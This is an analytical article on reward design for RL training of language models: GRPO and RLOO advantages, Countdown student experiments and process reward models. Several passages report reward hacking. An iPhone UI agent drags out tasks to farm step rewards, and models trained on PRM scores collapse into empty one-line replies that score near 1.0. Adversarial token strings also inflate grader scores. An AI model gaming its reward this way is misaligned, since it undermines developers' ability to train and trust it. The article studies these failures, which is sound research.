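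In a group with both right and wrong answers, a small weight on step credit helps under both methods, because the gap between them keeps the standard deviation large. If the correct rollout's reward of 1.0 comes entirely from its answer, cutting the step bonuses to a tenth changes the well-scored wrong rollout's GRPO advantage from +0.5 to −0.30. The advantage becomes negative once the bonuses fall below about 45% of their original size.

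For a wrong rollout to beat a correct one outright, its lead in step credit has to exceed the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on a rollout's total step score $s$, the condition is

$$\lambda\,(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}) > \alpha$$

If total step scores lie between 0 and $S$, a developer can rule this out by keeping $\lambda S$ below $\alpha$. The distance-based score from the Game of 24 example does not meet this condition. Even with 1 point added for the correct answer, the correct solution scores about 2.11, while the wrong one that opens with 8 × 3 = 24 scores 2.17.

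If those two solutions form the whole group, RLOO gives the wrong solution an advantage of about +0.06 and the correct one about −0.06. GRPO gives them +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that gives separate advantages to the steps. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each step the sum of its own normalised score and those of the steps after it. Applied to the same pair, with no outcome reward, it gives the following:

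| Solution | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 8 × 3 = 24; 7 − 2 = 5; 24 − 5 = 19 | +1.16 | +0.16 | −0.83 |
| Correct: 8 − 2 = 6; 7 − 3 = 4; 4 × 6 = 24 | −1.16 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Of the six steps, the one that makes the solution wrong gets the largest positive advantage, and the opening step of the correct solution gets the largest negative advantage. Computing a separate advantage for each step assigns credit more precisely, but it can't correct a score that ranks the steps wrongly.

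*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which preserves distinctions that the combined total can hide. The raw size of the step bonuses then no longer matters, even in a mixed group. In the group of eight, where the correct rollout earns nothing for its steps, the two normalised rewards add up to 1.50 for the correct rollout and 2.15 for the well-scored wrong one. Only a weight applied after normalisation can then limit step credit.

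### Correct solutions with negative advantages

Training can also push a model away from a correct solution. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, studied this error in models that write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They consider a reward of $\alpha$ for a correct proof plus a weighted average of auxiliary scores, each between 0 and 1. They claim to prove that some correct rollout gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct rollouts' average reward is below the group's average.

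The group's average lies between the averages of its correct and wrong rollouts, so this condition amounts to

$$\bar s_{\text{wrong}} - \bar s_{\text{right}} > \alpha$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean auxiliary score. The proof also assumes that auxiliary scores are independent of correctness. But then the two means are equal on average, and the condition can hold only by chance in a particular group. It can never hold if $\alpha$ is 1 or more, because the auxiliary scores can't differ by more than 1.

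The paper's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, and four correct rollouts have auxiliary scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, while one wrong rollout scores 0. The total rewards are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.4. The correct rollouts average 1.75, well above the group mean, yet the fourth gets a GRPO advantage of −0.5. So the paper's conclusion is right, but the problem arises more easily than its condition implies. A correct rollout can get a negative advantage by scoring well below the other correct ones, even if no wrong rollout outscores a correct one.

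A developer may want to discourage the fourth rollout if it was a lucky guess, but if it was a sound solution with an unusual layout, the model loses correct reasoning. Step credit is also unlikely to be independent of whether the answer is correct, since good steps usually make a correct answer more likely. That makes the paper's condition even rarer, except where a score systematically favours dead ends, as one based on distance to the target can.

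Yan and colleagues also compared a reward for correctness alone with one that added terms for brevity and lack of repetition, both under ordinary GRPO. The mixed reward lowered the pass rate on MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, from 84.8% to 83.2%. The number of problems solved fell from 61 to 59 on MathOlympiadBench and from 27 to 24 on PutnamBench, a set of university-level problems. These are averages over ten runs, but the drops are small. The added terms did not score proof steps, and pressure to write shorter proofs could have caused the drops by itself, so the comparison is weak evidence that negative advantages on correct proofs caused them.

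### When step credit decides the ranking

In a training run at Apple, step credit had no effective limit. Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, trained a model to operate iPhone apps by looking at the screen. They used GRPO with groups of four. A language model judge gave 1 point for each step that made progress, for up to 30 steps. Completing the task earned 10 points, and getting as far as an unavoidable barrier, such as a paywall, earned 5. Nothing earned less than 0, not even failed actions, steps based on hallucinated reasoning or running out of time.

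A wrong rollout could therefore score higher than a correct one if it earned more than 10 extra step points. Suppose one rollout finishes the task in six good steps and earns 16 points, while three others use all 30 steps without finishing and earn 25, 20 and 12.

| Rollout | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed in 6 steps | 16 | −0.47 |
| Not completed, 25 good steps | 25 | +1.40 |
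| Not completed, 20 good steps | 20 | +0.36 |
| Not completed, 12 good steps | 12 | −1.30 |

These rewards are invented, but the agent learned the behaviour they favour. Duan and colleagues report that it prolonged its attempts at the task so that it could collect step rewards instead of finishing. They concluded that a rollout's rank within its group depended largely on how much step credit it had accumulated.

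They attribute much of the problem to the lack of penalties. Subtracting a point from every step would have reduced the reward for longer rollouts more. A good step would then earn 0 and a bad one −1, so the agent could gain nothing by adding steps. Subtracting the same amount from every rollout's total would have changed nothing, because the baseline would fall by the same amount. In Countdown, the player can't gain reward by adding steps if it must use every number and can't backtrack, because every complete solution then has the same number of steps.

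For their main experiments, the researchers switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict future rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. They also added penalties and halved the value of step credit for each step further into the future. After two passes through the training tasks, this version did better than PPO with only a reward at the end on two of three tests. It completed 32.4% of tasks against 21.6% on UINavBench, which uses real iPhone apps, and 32.8% against 19.8% on Android apps, but 2.3% against 7.5% on a set of synthetic iPhone apps. Because the researchers changed the algorithm, the penalties and the discounting together, it's unclear from the results which change stopped the agent from prolonging its attempts.

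## What happened when Countdown models were trained on step rewards?

The most direct evidence comes from student projects at Stanford, whose results conflict. In one project, rewarding valid steps lowered the model's pass@1 on Countdown from 0.52 to 0.37. In another, a bonus for legal steps raised pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.60. Published Countdown experiments mostly reward the final answer, though some, such as *Back on Track*, also give a little credit for a wrong answer that uses the right numbers. There seems to be no published comparison of step rewards with outcome rewards on this puzzle.

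The student reports were due on June 8, 2026, according to Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the "2025" in their footers is probably left over from a template. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists them as default projects, in which students build a basic reinforcement learning setup for a language model and then try to improve it.

All the projects train Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They first train it to imitate worked solutions, then train it with reinforcement learning, usually RLOO. Most puzzles have three or four numbers, and the answer must use each exactly once. Most of the projects test on 50 puzzles and sample at least 16 solutions for each. The ordinary reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, so the runs described here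 as "outcome-only" also give a small credit for correct format.

### Rewarding valid traces

One pair of students replaced the model's free-form reasoning with a fixed-format record of its search, called a structured trace. Each line either lists the numbers still available or shows one attempted operation on them. For 2, 3, 7 and 8 with a target of 24, a trace might list the four numbers, show 8 − 2 = 6, list 3, 6 and 7, and continue until only 24 is left. The model then writes its answer as an expression in the original numbers.

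A program can check such a trace line by line. The students' checker tests whether both numbers in an operation were available, whether the arithmetic is right, whether the next list follows from the operation, whether the model has repeated an operation and whether the trace ends at the target. It doesn't test whether the target can still be reached after each step, so 8 × 3 = 24 would pass as a valid first step.

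Teaching the model to write traces took about a dozen versions of the training data. The final version had 2,355 examples written by a search program, mostly direct solutions with a few that backtracked once. Small details had large effects. With one dataset, the model kept writing after every answer it completed, and its pass@1 was 0.04. Marking the end of each example, with the data otherwise unchanged, raised pass@1 to 0.26.

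The students trained the best of these starting models separately under each of several rewards, for 50 RLOO updates with eight rollouts per group. The table shows the runs for which they published diagnostics. "Different responses" is the average number of distinct solutions among the 16 sampled for each puzzle. The last two columns are counts over all 800 sampled solutions.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | Different responses | Answers with the wrong numbers | × or ÷ in traces |
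|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.274 | 0.700 | 13.22 | 413 | 313 |
| Outcome-only | 0.524 | 0.700 | 8.66 | 274 | 365 |
| Credit for valid traces | 0.373 | 0.420 | 1.70 | 107 | 0 |
| Trace bonus only if the answer is correct | 0.466 | 0.540 | 3.22 | 116 | 3 |
| No trace credit in all-wrong groups | 0.374 | 0.520 | 8.60 | 354 | 178 |
| Bonus for correct traces with more valid attempts | 0.405 | 0.480 | 5.32 | 357 | 213 |
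| The same, with extra reward on hard puzzles | 0.389 | 0.480 | 6.04 | 233 | 15 |
| Outcome-only, choosing puzzles of mixed success | 0.425 | 0.580 | 7.18 | 317 | 129 |

Outcome-only training nearly doubled pass@1 but did not change pass@16. The model solved 35 of the 50 puzzles at least once both before and after training, so training mainly made it more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

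Credit for valid traces still improved pass@1 over imitation alone, but by much less than outcome-only training did, and the number of puzzles solved at least once fell to 21. The model wrote fewer than two different solutions per puzzle on average and stopped using multiplication and division. It was right 89% of the time on the 21 puzzles it could solve, while the outcome-only model was right 75% of the time on the 35 it could solve.

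The students give an example with the numbers 96, 74, 94 and 54 and a target of 40. The outcome-only model often found (74 − 54) × (96 − 94) = 40. Several of the models trained with trace credit instead wrote sums such as (74 − 54) + (96 − 94), which equals 22. Adding and subtracting these four numbers can't give 40, so a model that no longer multiplies can't solve the puzzle, no matter how many attempts it makes.

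The reward did not explicitly favour addition, but rewarding valid steps favours the operations that a model gets right most often, and a small model probably makes fewer mistakes when adding and subtracting.

### All-wrong groups and gating

The students' main explanation is that trace credit in all-wrong groups reinforced the tidiest wrong solutions.

They tested a version that withheld trace credit from all-wrong groups. Variety recovered almost completely, from 1.70 different responses per puzzle to 8.60, and the model used multiplication and division again. But pass@1 stayed at 0.374, and pass@16 rose only to 0.520. Trace credit for all-wrong groups may therefore explain the loss of variety, but it doesn't explain why the model solved fewer puzzles than with outcome-only training.

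The students also tried a gated reward, which gave a small bonus only for correct answers whose traces reached the target. Pass@1 was 0.466, the best of the runs with trace credit but still below the outcome-only result, and the model solved only 27 puzzles at least once. Wrong solutions received no trace credit, so this reward can't have lowered coverage by rewarding them.

The students argue that the bonus appears only on puzzles the model already solves some of the time. Hard puzzles still provide almost no useful signal, while easier ones push the model towards short traces that already work, mostly additions and subtractions. This explanation is incomplete, because the model also learns little from an outcome reward on puzzles it never solves.

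Gating adds a preference among correct solutions. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, an outcome reward scores them equally and the update is zero. With the bonus, correct solutions with orderly traces score higher than those with messy ones, so training keeps narrowing the model's responses on puzzles it has already mastered. The fall to 3.22 different responses fits this account, though the students did not test it separately.

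They also tried to repair the gated reward. A stronger incentive for varied output gave a pass@1 of 0.436 and a pass@16 of 0.560. When they rewarded correct traces that contained more valid attempts, the model used multiplication and division again but solved fewer puzzles, because its longer traces led to more answers with the wrong numbers.

Two other runs complicate the case against step rewards, because they used only the outcome reward and still scored below the plain outcome-only run. One sampled larger groups with more randomness, and its pass@16 fell to 0.440, almost as low as with credit for valid traces. The other changed only which puzzles the model practised on, and it reached 0.580. Every change the students made to the plain run lowered both scores, so that run either had unusually good settings or was partly lucky. The difference between 35 solved puzzles and 21 is large enough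 to take seriously, but the smaller differences among the variants aren't a reliable ranking of the rewards.

### Reaching the target and answering wrongly

Much of the remaining error came after the search had succeeded. In one trace, the numbers were 79, 8, 27 and 47 and the target was 91:

- 79 + 47 = 126, leaving 8, 27, 126
- 126 − 27 = 99, leaving 8, 99
- 99 − 8 = 91, leaving 91

The model then answered ((126 − 27) − 8). This equals 91, but 126 isn't one of the original numbers. The correct answer was ((79 + 47) − 27) − 8. The outcome check gave the solution only the 0.1 for format, although every step was valid and the target was still reachable after each one. This is the same mistake as answering 4 × 6 after correctly making 4 and 6 from 2, 3, 7 and 8.

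After outcome-only training, 274 of the model's 381 wrong solutions (72%) used numbers that the puzzle didn't allow. When valid traces earned credit, 107 of 502 wrong solutions (21%) did. That model used the right numbers more often but reached the target less often, so its failures were different from the one in the target-91 trace. In the run that rewarded extra valid attempts, 75% of wrong solutions used disallowed numbers.

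The students concluded that a trace should record where each number came from. If the list of remaining numbers showed (79 + 47) instead of 126, the model could copy the expression into its answer. They did not test this, but another project did something similar by having the model write its solution as a short program. The project's checker followed each value back to the original numbers, so a program could use an intermediate result without breaking the rules.

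The reward for a program was the sum of five parts: 0.05 for format, 0.10 if the checker could parse it, 0.15 if it ran, 0.20 if it used the right numbers and 0.50 if it also reached the target. In one problem, the model was given the numbers 83, 78, 1 and 39 and a target of 82. It wrote (83 − 78) + 39 − 1, which equals 43. This received a reward of 0.50, half that of a correct solution and five times what the ordinary reward would have given.

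Even so, pass@1 rose from 0.551 with ordinary RLOO to 0.613. The model used the right numbers in 93% of its answers. The gain disappeared when the model had two attempts, and pass@16 fell from 0.78 to 0.72. After training, the model usually wrote the whole calculation on one line, so by then the reward had little effect on separate steps. The students changed the prompt and the output format along with the reward, so the higher pass@1 may be due as much to writing programs as to the partial credit.

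Malhotra and Ding, in *Making RLOO Learn From Better Signals*, dropped a plan for denser rewards after examining how their models failed. They instead trained the model to commit to answers that it could recover from its own reasoning. This addresses the target-91 mistake more directly than rewarding the steps that come before it.

### A bonus for legal steps that helped

A different pair of students got the opposite result with free-form reasoning. They kept the ordinary reward, added a bonus for legal steps and subtracted a penalty for illegal ones:

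$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{legal}} - \lambda_2 R_{\text{illegal}}$$

They set the weights to 0.05 so that the answer would count most. The checker scored only the lines of arithmetic in the model's text, so that the model couldn't earn more reward by writing longer explanations. A step was legal if the calculation was right and both numbers were still available.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
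|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Outcome-only | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Legal-step bonus and penalty | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Outcome-only, adaptive choice of puzzles | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Bonus and penalty, adaptive choice of puzzles | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The bonus improved both first-attempt accuracy and the chance of success within 16 attempts (pass@16), although pass@16 stayed below its level before reinforcement learning. In an example with 62, 43 and 8 and a target of 27, the outcome-only model calculated 62 − 43 = 19 and 19 + 8 = 27, but then answered (8 + 62) − 43 + 8, which uses the 8 twice and equals 35. The model trained with the bonus made the same calculation and answered (62 − 43) + 8. One example can't show that the bonus caused the difference, but a penalty for reusing numbers could plausibly teach a model to use each number only once.

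The students describe the credited steps as "progress-making", but the reward only checks whether a step is legal. With the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8, the step 8 × 3 = 24 would earn the same bonus as 8 − 2 = 6, although only the second can lead to a solution. Their result is therefore evidence that a small reward for following the rules can help a weak model. They didn't test whether rewarding steps that keep the puzzle solvable would help more, and they list such a reward as future work.

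The last run in the table is a partial repeat, because it combined the same bonus with adaptive sampling of puzzles. It scored 0.54, the same as adaptive sampling without the bonus. The students describe the gap between this score and the 0.60 for the bonus alone as about three puzzles and within the noise. They attribute it to extra randomness from the adaptive sampling, which stayed close to uniform throughout training. If the sampling made so little difference, the two runs with the bonus suggest a gain of between 4 and 10 points over the outcome-only run.

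### Why the two results might differ

| | Credit for valid traces | Legal-step bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning format | Structured trace | Free-form text |
| Starting model | Imitated traces from a search program | Imitated ordinary worked solutions |
| Weight on steps | Not reported | 0.05 |
| Penalty for illegal steps | Only in a separate variant | Yes |
| Length of training | 50 updates | 100 rounds |
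| Puzzles per update | 64 | 128 |
| Change in pass@1 | 0.524 to 0.373 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Change in pass@16 | 0.70 to 0.42 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

The format is probably the most important difference. A model that reasons in ordinary text can miscalculate or lose track of its numbers, so a reward for valid steps can help correct those errors. The structured-trace model had already been trained in the rules on examples from a search program, and the students who built it concluded that local validity was no longer its main problem. A reward for valid steps then had less to improve, and could still push the model towards the easiest operations.

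The size of the step credit could matter just as much. At a weight of 0.05, a few legal steps can't make up the gap of 0.9 between a correct answer and a well-formed wrong one. The small weight also limits how much the bonuses affect training in groups where every answer is wrong, since RLOO's advantages shrink with the bonuses. The report on structured traces contains no formula or weights for its step credit. If the credit was large, its size alone might explain most of the damage, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

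The penalty is a weaker explanation. The students who used structured traces tried a version with small, capped penalties and got a pass@1 of 0.361 and a pass@16 of 0.480, no better than their other rewards. The penalty could still help in free-form text, where the model has more ways to break the rules. A useful comparison, which none of these Countdown projects ran, would keep the penalty but give no reward for legal steps, as in the version of the Game of 24 that Wei and colleagues used.

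Training length may also account for some of the gap. With free-form text and the ordinary reward, the structured-trace students' pass@1 rose from 0.548 after 50 updates to 0.640 after 200, and their pass@16 rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so 50 updates were too few to show where training would end up. It's less likely that more training would have rescued the model that received credit for valid traces, because RLOO learns from differences between rollouts and this model's solutions had become nearly identical.

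### Credit for a near miss

Other students left the steps alone and gave partial credit to wrong final expressions. One paid more for an expression whose value was closer to the target. If a well-formed answer had the wrong value $v$ and the target was $g$, its reward was

$$0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + |v - g|}$$

A wrong answer that missed the target by 1 earned 0.14, and one far from the target earned little more than 0.1. The student limited the reward for wrong answers because models in earlier versions had collected partial credit for short, incorrect solutions.

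This partial-credit reward raised pass@1 from 41.2% to 50.4%, but the advantage shrank with more attempts, and at pass@16 the model was slightly behind, with 62.0% against 63.6%. The student found that the model opened its solutions with almost the same sentence every time, and that when its usual approach failed, its other attempts failed in the same way. The student attributes this to a collapse in the variety of the model's output. The training curves don't clearly support that explanation, because the randomness of the model's word choices ended slightly higher with partial credit (about 0.2) than without it (about 0.15).

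Another project measured closeness by the structure of the expression instead of its value. A search program listed every correct solution to the puzzle, and the reward depended on how many numbers or operators separated the model's expression from the nearest one. For $d$ differences, a wrong expression earned

$$0.1 + 0.5\,e^{-d/2}$$

The expression (7 − 3) × (8 + 2) misses 24 by 16 but is one operator away from a solution. It would earn about 0.105 from the value-based reward and about 0.40 from the structural reward. The student had to restrict this credit to expressions that used the right numbers, because the model had learned to earn it with answers such as 1 + 1.

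This time the effect went the other way:

| Test | Measure | Outcome-only | Structural credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 puzzles, three or four numbers | pass@1 | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| | pass@16 | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| 50 puzzles, five numbers | pass@1 | 0.16% | 0.98% |
| | pass@16 | 1.8% | 5.0% |

The model trained with structural credit tried more equations in each solution and found more distinct correct solutions to the same puzzle, so partial credit doesn't have to reduce variety. A model can earn structural credit by getting closer to any correct solution, but it can earn credit for valid steps without getting closer to one.

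The five-number puzzles are the more interesting test because nearly every group there is all-wrong. Outcome-only training settled at an average reward of 0.1, which is what a model gets for well-formed wrong answers, and finished below the imitation-only model's pass@1 of 0.41%. Only structural credit improved on the imitation-only model, which suggests that wrong solutions can be worth learning from when the score reflects how close they are to a correct one. But with 128 samples for each of 50 puzzles, its pass@1 of 0.98% is only about 63 correct solutions, which may come from just a few puzzles.

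The result also depended on a setting that controls how fast the credit fades with distance. The student tried four values, and only the one in the formula beat outcome-only training on average across 1 to 16 attempts. In a further test on 400 new puzzles, structural credit again scored higher at 16 attempts, by 3.75 points. At the first attempt the two methods were almost equal, with 28.6% for outcome-only training and 28.1% for structural credit.

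Even the basic 0.1 reward for format may have done harm in one student project, which started the model on easy puzzles and added harder ones once its average reward passed 0.6. This schedule raised pass@1 from about 0.66 to 0.716 with GRPO, but with RLOO it left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The RLOO model also kept writing new answers after giving a correct one. The students blame the format credit, because RLOO earned more reward during training with the schedule than without it.

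That explanation is doubtful. A model that earned only format credit would average 0.1, far less than plain RLOO earned, and easy puzzles would raise the training reward anyway. The students' training code stopped each solution at the end of its first answer, so continuing past that point had no consequence in training. This looks like a better explanation for the loops.

### How much fifty puzzles can settle

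With 50 puzzles, the standard error of a pass@1 score can be as high as 7 percentage points, since $0.5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$. The error in a comparison is often smaller when both models are tested on the same puzzles, but a 10-point difference is still equivalent to only five puzzles. Sampling more solutions for each puzzle doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the structural-credit project, the outcome-only model's pass@1 was 57.8% on the original 50 puzzles and 28.6% on the 400 new ones, so the two sets must differ greatly in difficulty.

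The main comparisons are also uncertain because they rest on one training run for each reward, and a different random seed could give a different result. Ordinary RLOO with no extra step credit reached a pass@1 of 0.41, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.58 in four of these projects, all after about 100 updates. The projects used different group sizes and other settings, but the 17-point spread is larger than any gain the students reported from step or partial credit.

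Published Countdown experiments can be much larger. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* used 327,680 training puzzles and 1,024 test puzzles. With that many test puzzles, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points. The reward was only ever 1 or 0, so the experiment does not test step credit.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) covers mathematical reasoning more generally, but its design would help settle the disagreement. It trains the same small base model with GRPO, giving 90%, 50% or 10% of the weight to a process reward, equal to the proportion of correct steps, and the rest to an outcome reward. If this scheme were applied to Countdown, a wrong solution that opened with 8 × 3 = 24 and made no arithmetic errors would earn 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Repeating such a comparison with several random seeds, in both free-form text and structured traces,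 would separate the effect of the size of the step credit from that of the reasoning format.

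## Do learned step graders score wrong solutions highly?

Learned graders often give wrong solutions high scores. Sometimes the grader misjudges a step, and sometimes it judges every step correctly but the solution still fails. Only the second can happen in Countdown, where a program checks the arithmetic exactly. Most mathematics has no such program, and a PRM's predictions can be wrong.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the PRM scored a step 0.973 out of 1, although the step states that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reply is correct but incomplete. The problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ for which |2n − 7| = 3. The model's entire reply is one sentence explaining that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7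 = −3. The PRM scored it 0.99, although it never reaches the answer, 7. A more accurate PRM would lower the 0.973 but would have no reason to lower the 0.99, because the sentence it scored is correct.

### Changing the words and changing the logic

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether PRMs misjudge steps. It measures how much the scores change when written solutions are edited. A good grader's score should stay the same when an edit changes only the wording and fall sharply when an edit breaks the reasoning.

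They tested two open PRMs with seven billion parameters each. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark for step graders. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit, four of which kept the meaning. The other four broke the reasoning or the link between the solution and its question. One changes the distance from Jeff's home to his work from 3 miles to 8 in the question, while the solution still uses 3. Another adds an unfounded assumption to a step, such as that two numbers are greater than 20. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5.

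| Edit | Should the score fall? | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
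| Question removed | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither PRM reacted much to changes in wording. Their reactions to broken reasoning were uneven, and the averages hide some of this variation. When the edit added an unfounded assumption, many of Qwen's scores dropped by the full 1 point while others hardly moved. The averages also don't measure how many errors the PRMs missed, because they depend on the starting scores. A solution that starts at 0.2, for example, can't lose 0.8.

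The published results for swapped questions contradict each other. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises a swapped question, with scores clustering around a fall of 0.8, and that Qwen largely fails to. But their table of averages shows a larger fall for Qwen than for Skywork. Skywork's average change in the table is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. The paper's plot and table can't both be right, so it's unclear which PRM handles this edit better.

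A PRM can give a high score after one of these edits without misjudging the step. If the question is about the length of a rope, "3 + 3 = 6 miles" is irrelevant, but the sum is still correct. A PRM that checks only the arithmetic would be right to accept it, just as a Countdown checker is right to accept 8 × 3 = 24 even when it leads to a dead end. A step that makes an unfounded assumption, however, is itself unsound. Qwen did much better than Skywork on these steps. Skywork's weaker result is partly excusable because it predicts success, and a solution with an unfounded assumption may still reach the right answer.

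Tiwari and colleagues also used gradient-based search to find token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked far better on a smaller Skywork PRM than on either of the larger ones.

### Training on a PRM's score alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the other used the Qwen PRM.

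| PRM supplying the reward | Reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | never above 3–4% | elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen | reached 1.0 within 100 updates | fell to 0% | one empty sentence |

With the Qwen PRM, the model gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM scores steps for errors, and this sentence contains none, so a perfect score is accurate. The reward was the lowest step score, so adding steps could not raise it, and a weak model that often makes mistakes does best by not attempting a solution.

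The Skywork PRM, in contrast, is meant to predict whether a solution will succeed, so its scores above 0.8 for solutions that almost always failed were errors.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers had the trained model attempt problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not been trained on. They then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again. If the reward had come from better reasoning, rephrasing should have changed the scores little.

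| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |
| From the trained model, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the average score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain. The researchers attribute the part that disappeared to style:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

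They call the other 57% the content component, but it doesn't show that the reasoning improved. A rephrased solution can keep its length, layout and order of steps, and the PRM may reward those too. The 43% could also be slightly too high if rephrasing lowers the score of any solution. In the editing test, rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, but that test used the larger Skywork PRM. Rephrasing the untrained model's solutions and scoring them with the smaller PRM would show how much of the drop is unrelated to training.

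The two PRMs differ in size, but the contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 suggests that tests on ordinary solutions may miss a PRM's sensitivity to style. Style may barely affect its scores on those solutions, even if the particular style that a model develops while training against it affects them strongly. If so, such tests will make a PRM look safer as a training reward than it is.

These runs used only one small model and problems from a single year of one competition, the AIME. The AIME has two versions a year with 15 problems each, so 3–4% accuracy is about one problem out of 30. With a model this weak, almost every group contains only wrong solutions, and even a perfect PRM might not have raised accuracy much. The rewards are therefore stronger evidence against the PRMs than the low accuracy is, because they climbed close to their maximum while the model learned nothing useful.

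*Reward Under Attack* concludes, in its lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, that current graders act more like "fluency detectors" than checkers of reasoning. This fits what happened with Skywork but is too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Qwen's failure in training had little to do with fluency, because its PRM gave full marks to a sentence with no mathematics in it.

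### PRM-only training with stronger models

Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL tried PRM-only training with more capable models and got better results. They compared two PRMs built from the same language model and trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human step labels, while the other learned without labels, from the language model's own probabilities of marking each step "+" or "−" when it read a batch of solutions together.

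Each PRM was used to train three Qwen2.5 models on the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with three runs for each pairing of PRM and model. The reward for a solution was roughly its lowest step score. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model in training | Answer check only | PRM from human labels only | PRM without labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% before collapse | 47.3% |
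| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6% before collapse |

With the human-label PRM, every model eventually collapsed into writing empty or nearly empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, and the smallest model after several hundred. With the label-free PRM, the two models specialised in mathematics completed all 532 updates and showed no sign of reward hacking. Both performed better at the end than the versions trained on correct answers alone.

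So a model can earn high PRM scores and also improve at mathematics, even when the reward includes no answer check. The smallest model shows the clearest gain, about 4 points. The figures marked "before collapse" look better than what a developer might get, because they come from the last saved version that still worked, and a developer would have to spot the collapse in time to use that version.

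The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed under the label-free PRM after about 100 updates. It learned to write a correct opening step and then stop. The reply about |2n − 7| = 3 comes from this run. Another reply answers a problem that gives two points on a parabola and asks for one of its coefficients. The model said it would start by using the two points, wrote nothing more and scored 0.98. The six examples that Gadetsky and colleagues published scored between 0.94 and 0.99. These replies contain more mathematics than the sentence Tiwari's model converged on, but they fail in the same way.

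*Stop Summation* (2025), the earlier paper that supplied the training method Gadetsky and colleagues used, reports that a model learned to answer mathematics problems with empty replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The paper notes that a PRM scores each step without seeing what comes next. A sensible first sentence therefore gets the same score whether it begins a full solution or is the whole reply.

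Their remedy was to add a check of the final answer. When Gadetsky and colleagues added one for 10% of the problems, it did not reliably prevent or delay the collapse. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the human-label PRM, the collapse came earlier than it did without the check. They suggest that checking a larger share of problems or using different weights might work better.

Surprisingly, the PRM trained on human labels was easier to exploit. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels generated by the label-free method. The model in training stopped giving empty replies, but it exploited this PRM by writing its whole solution as a single step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method. It remains unexplained why the human labels make empty replies score well.

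### A causal explanation for misjudged steps

Song and colleagues suggest that a PRM may give a false step a high score because of features unrelated to correctness, such as the step's length or a stock phrase. If annotators tend to give better labels to steps with such a feature, a PRM trained on those labels will learn to reward the feature as well as the reasoning.

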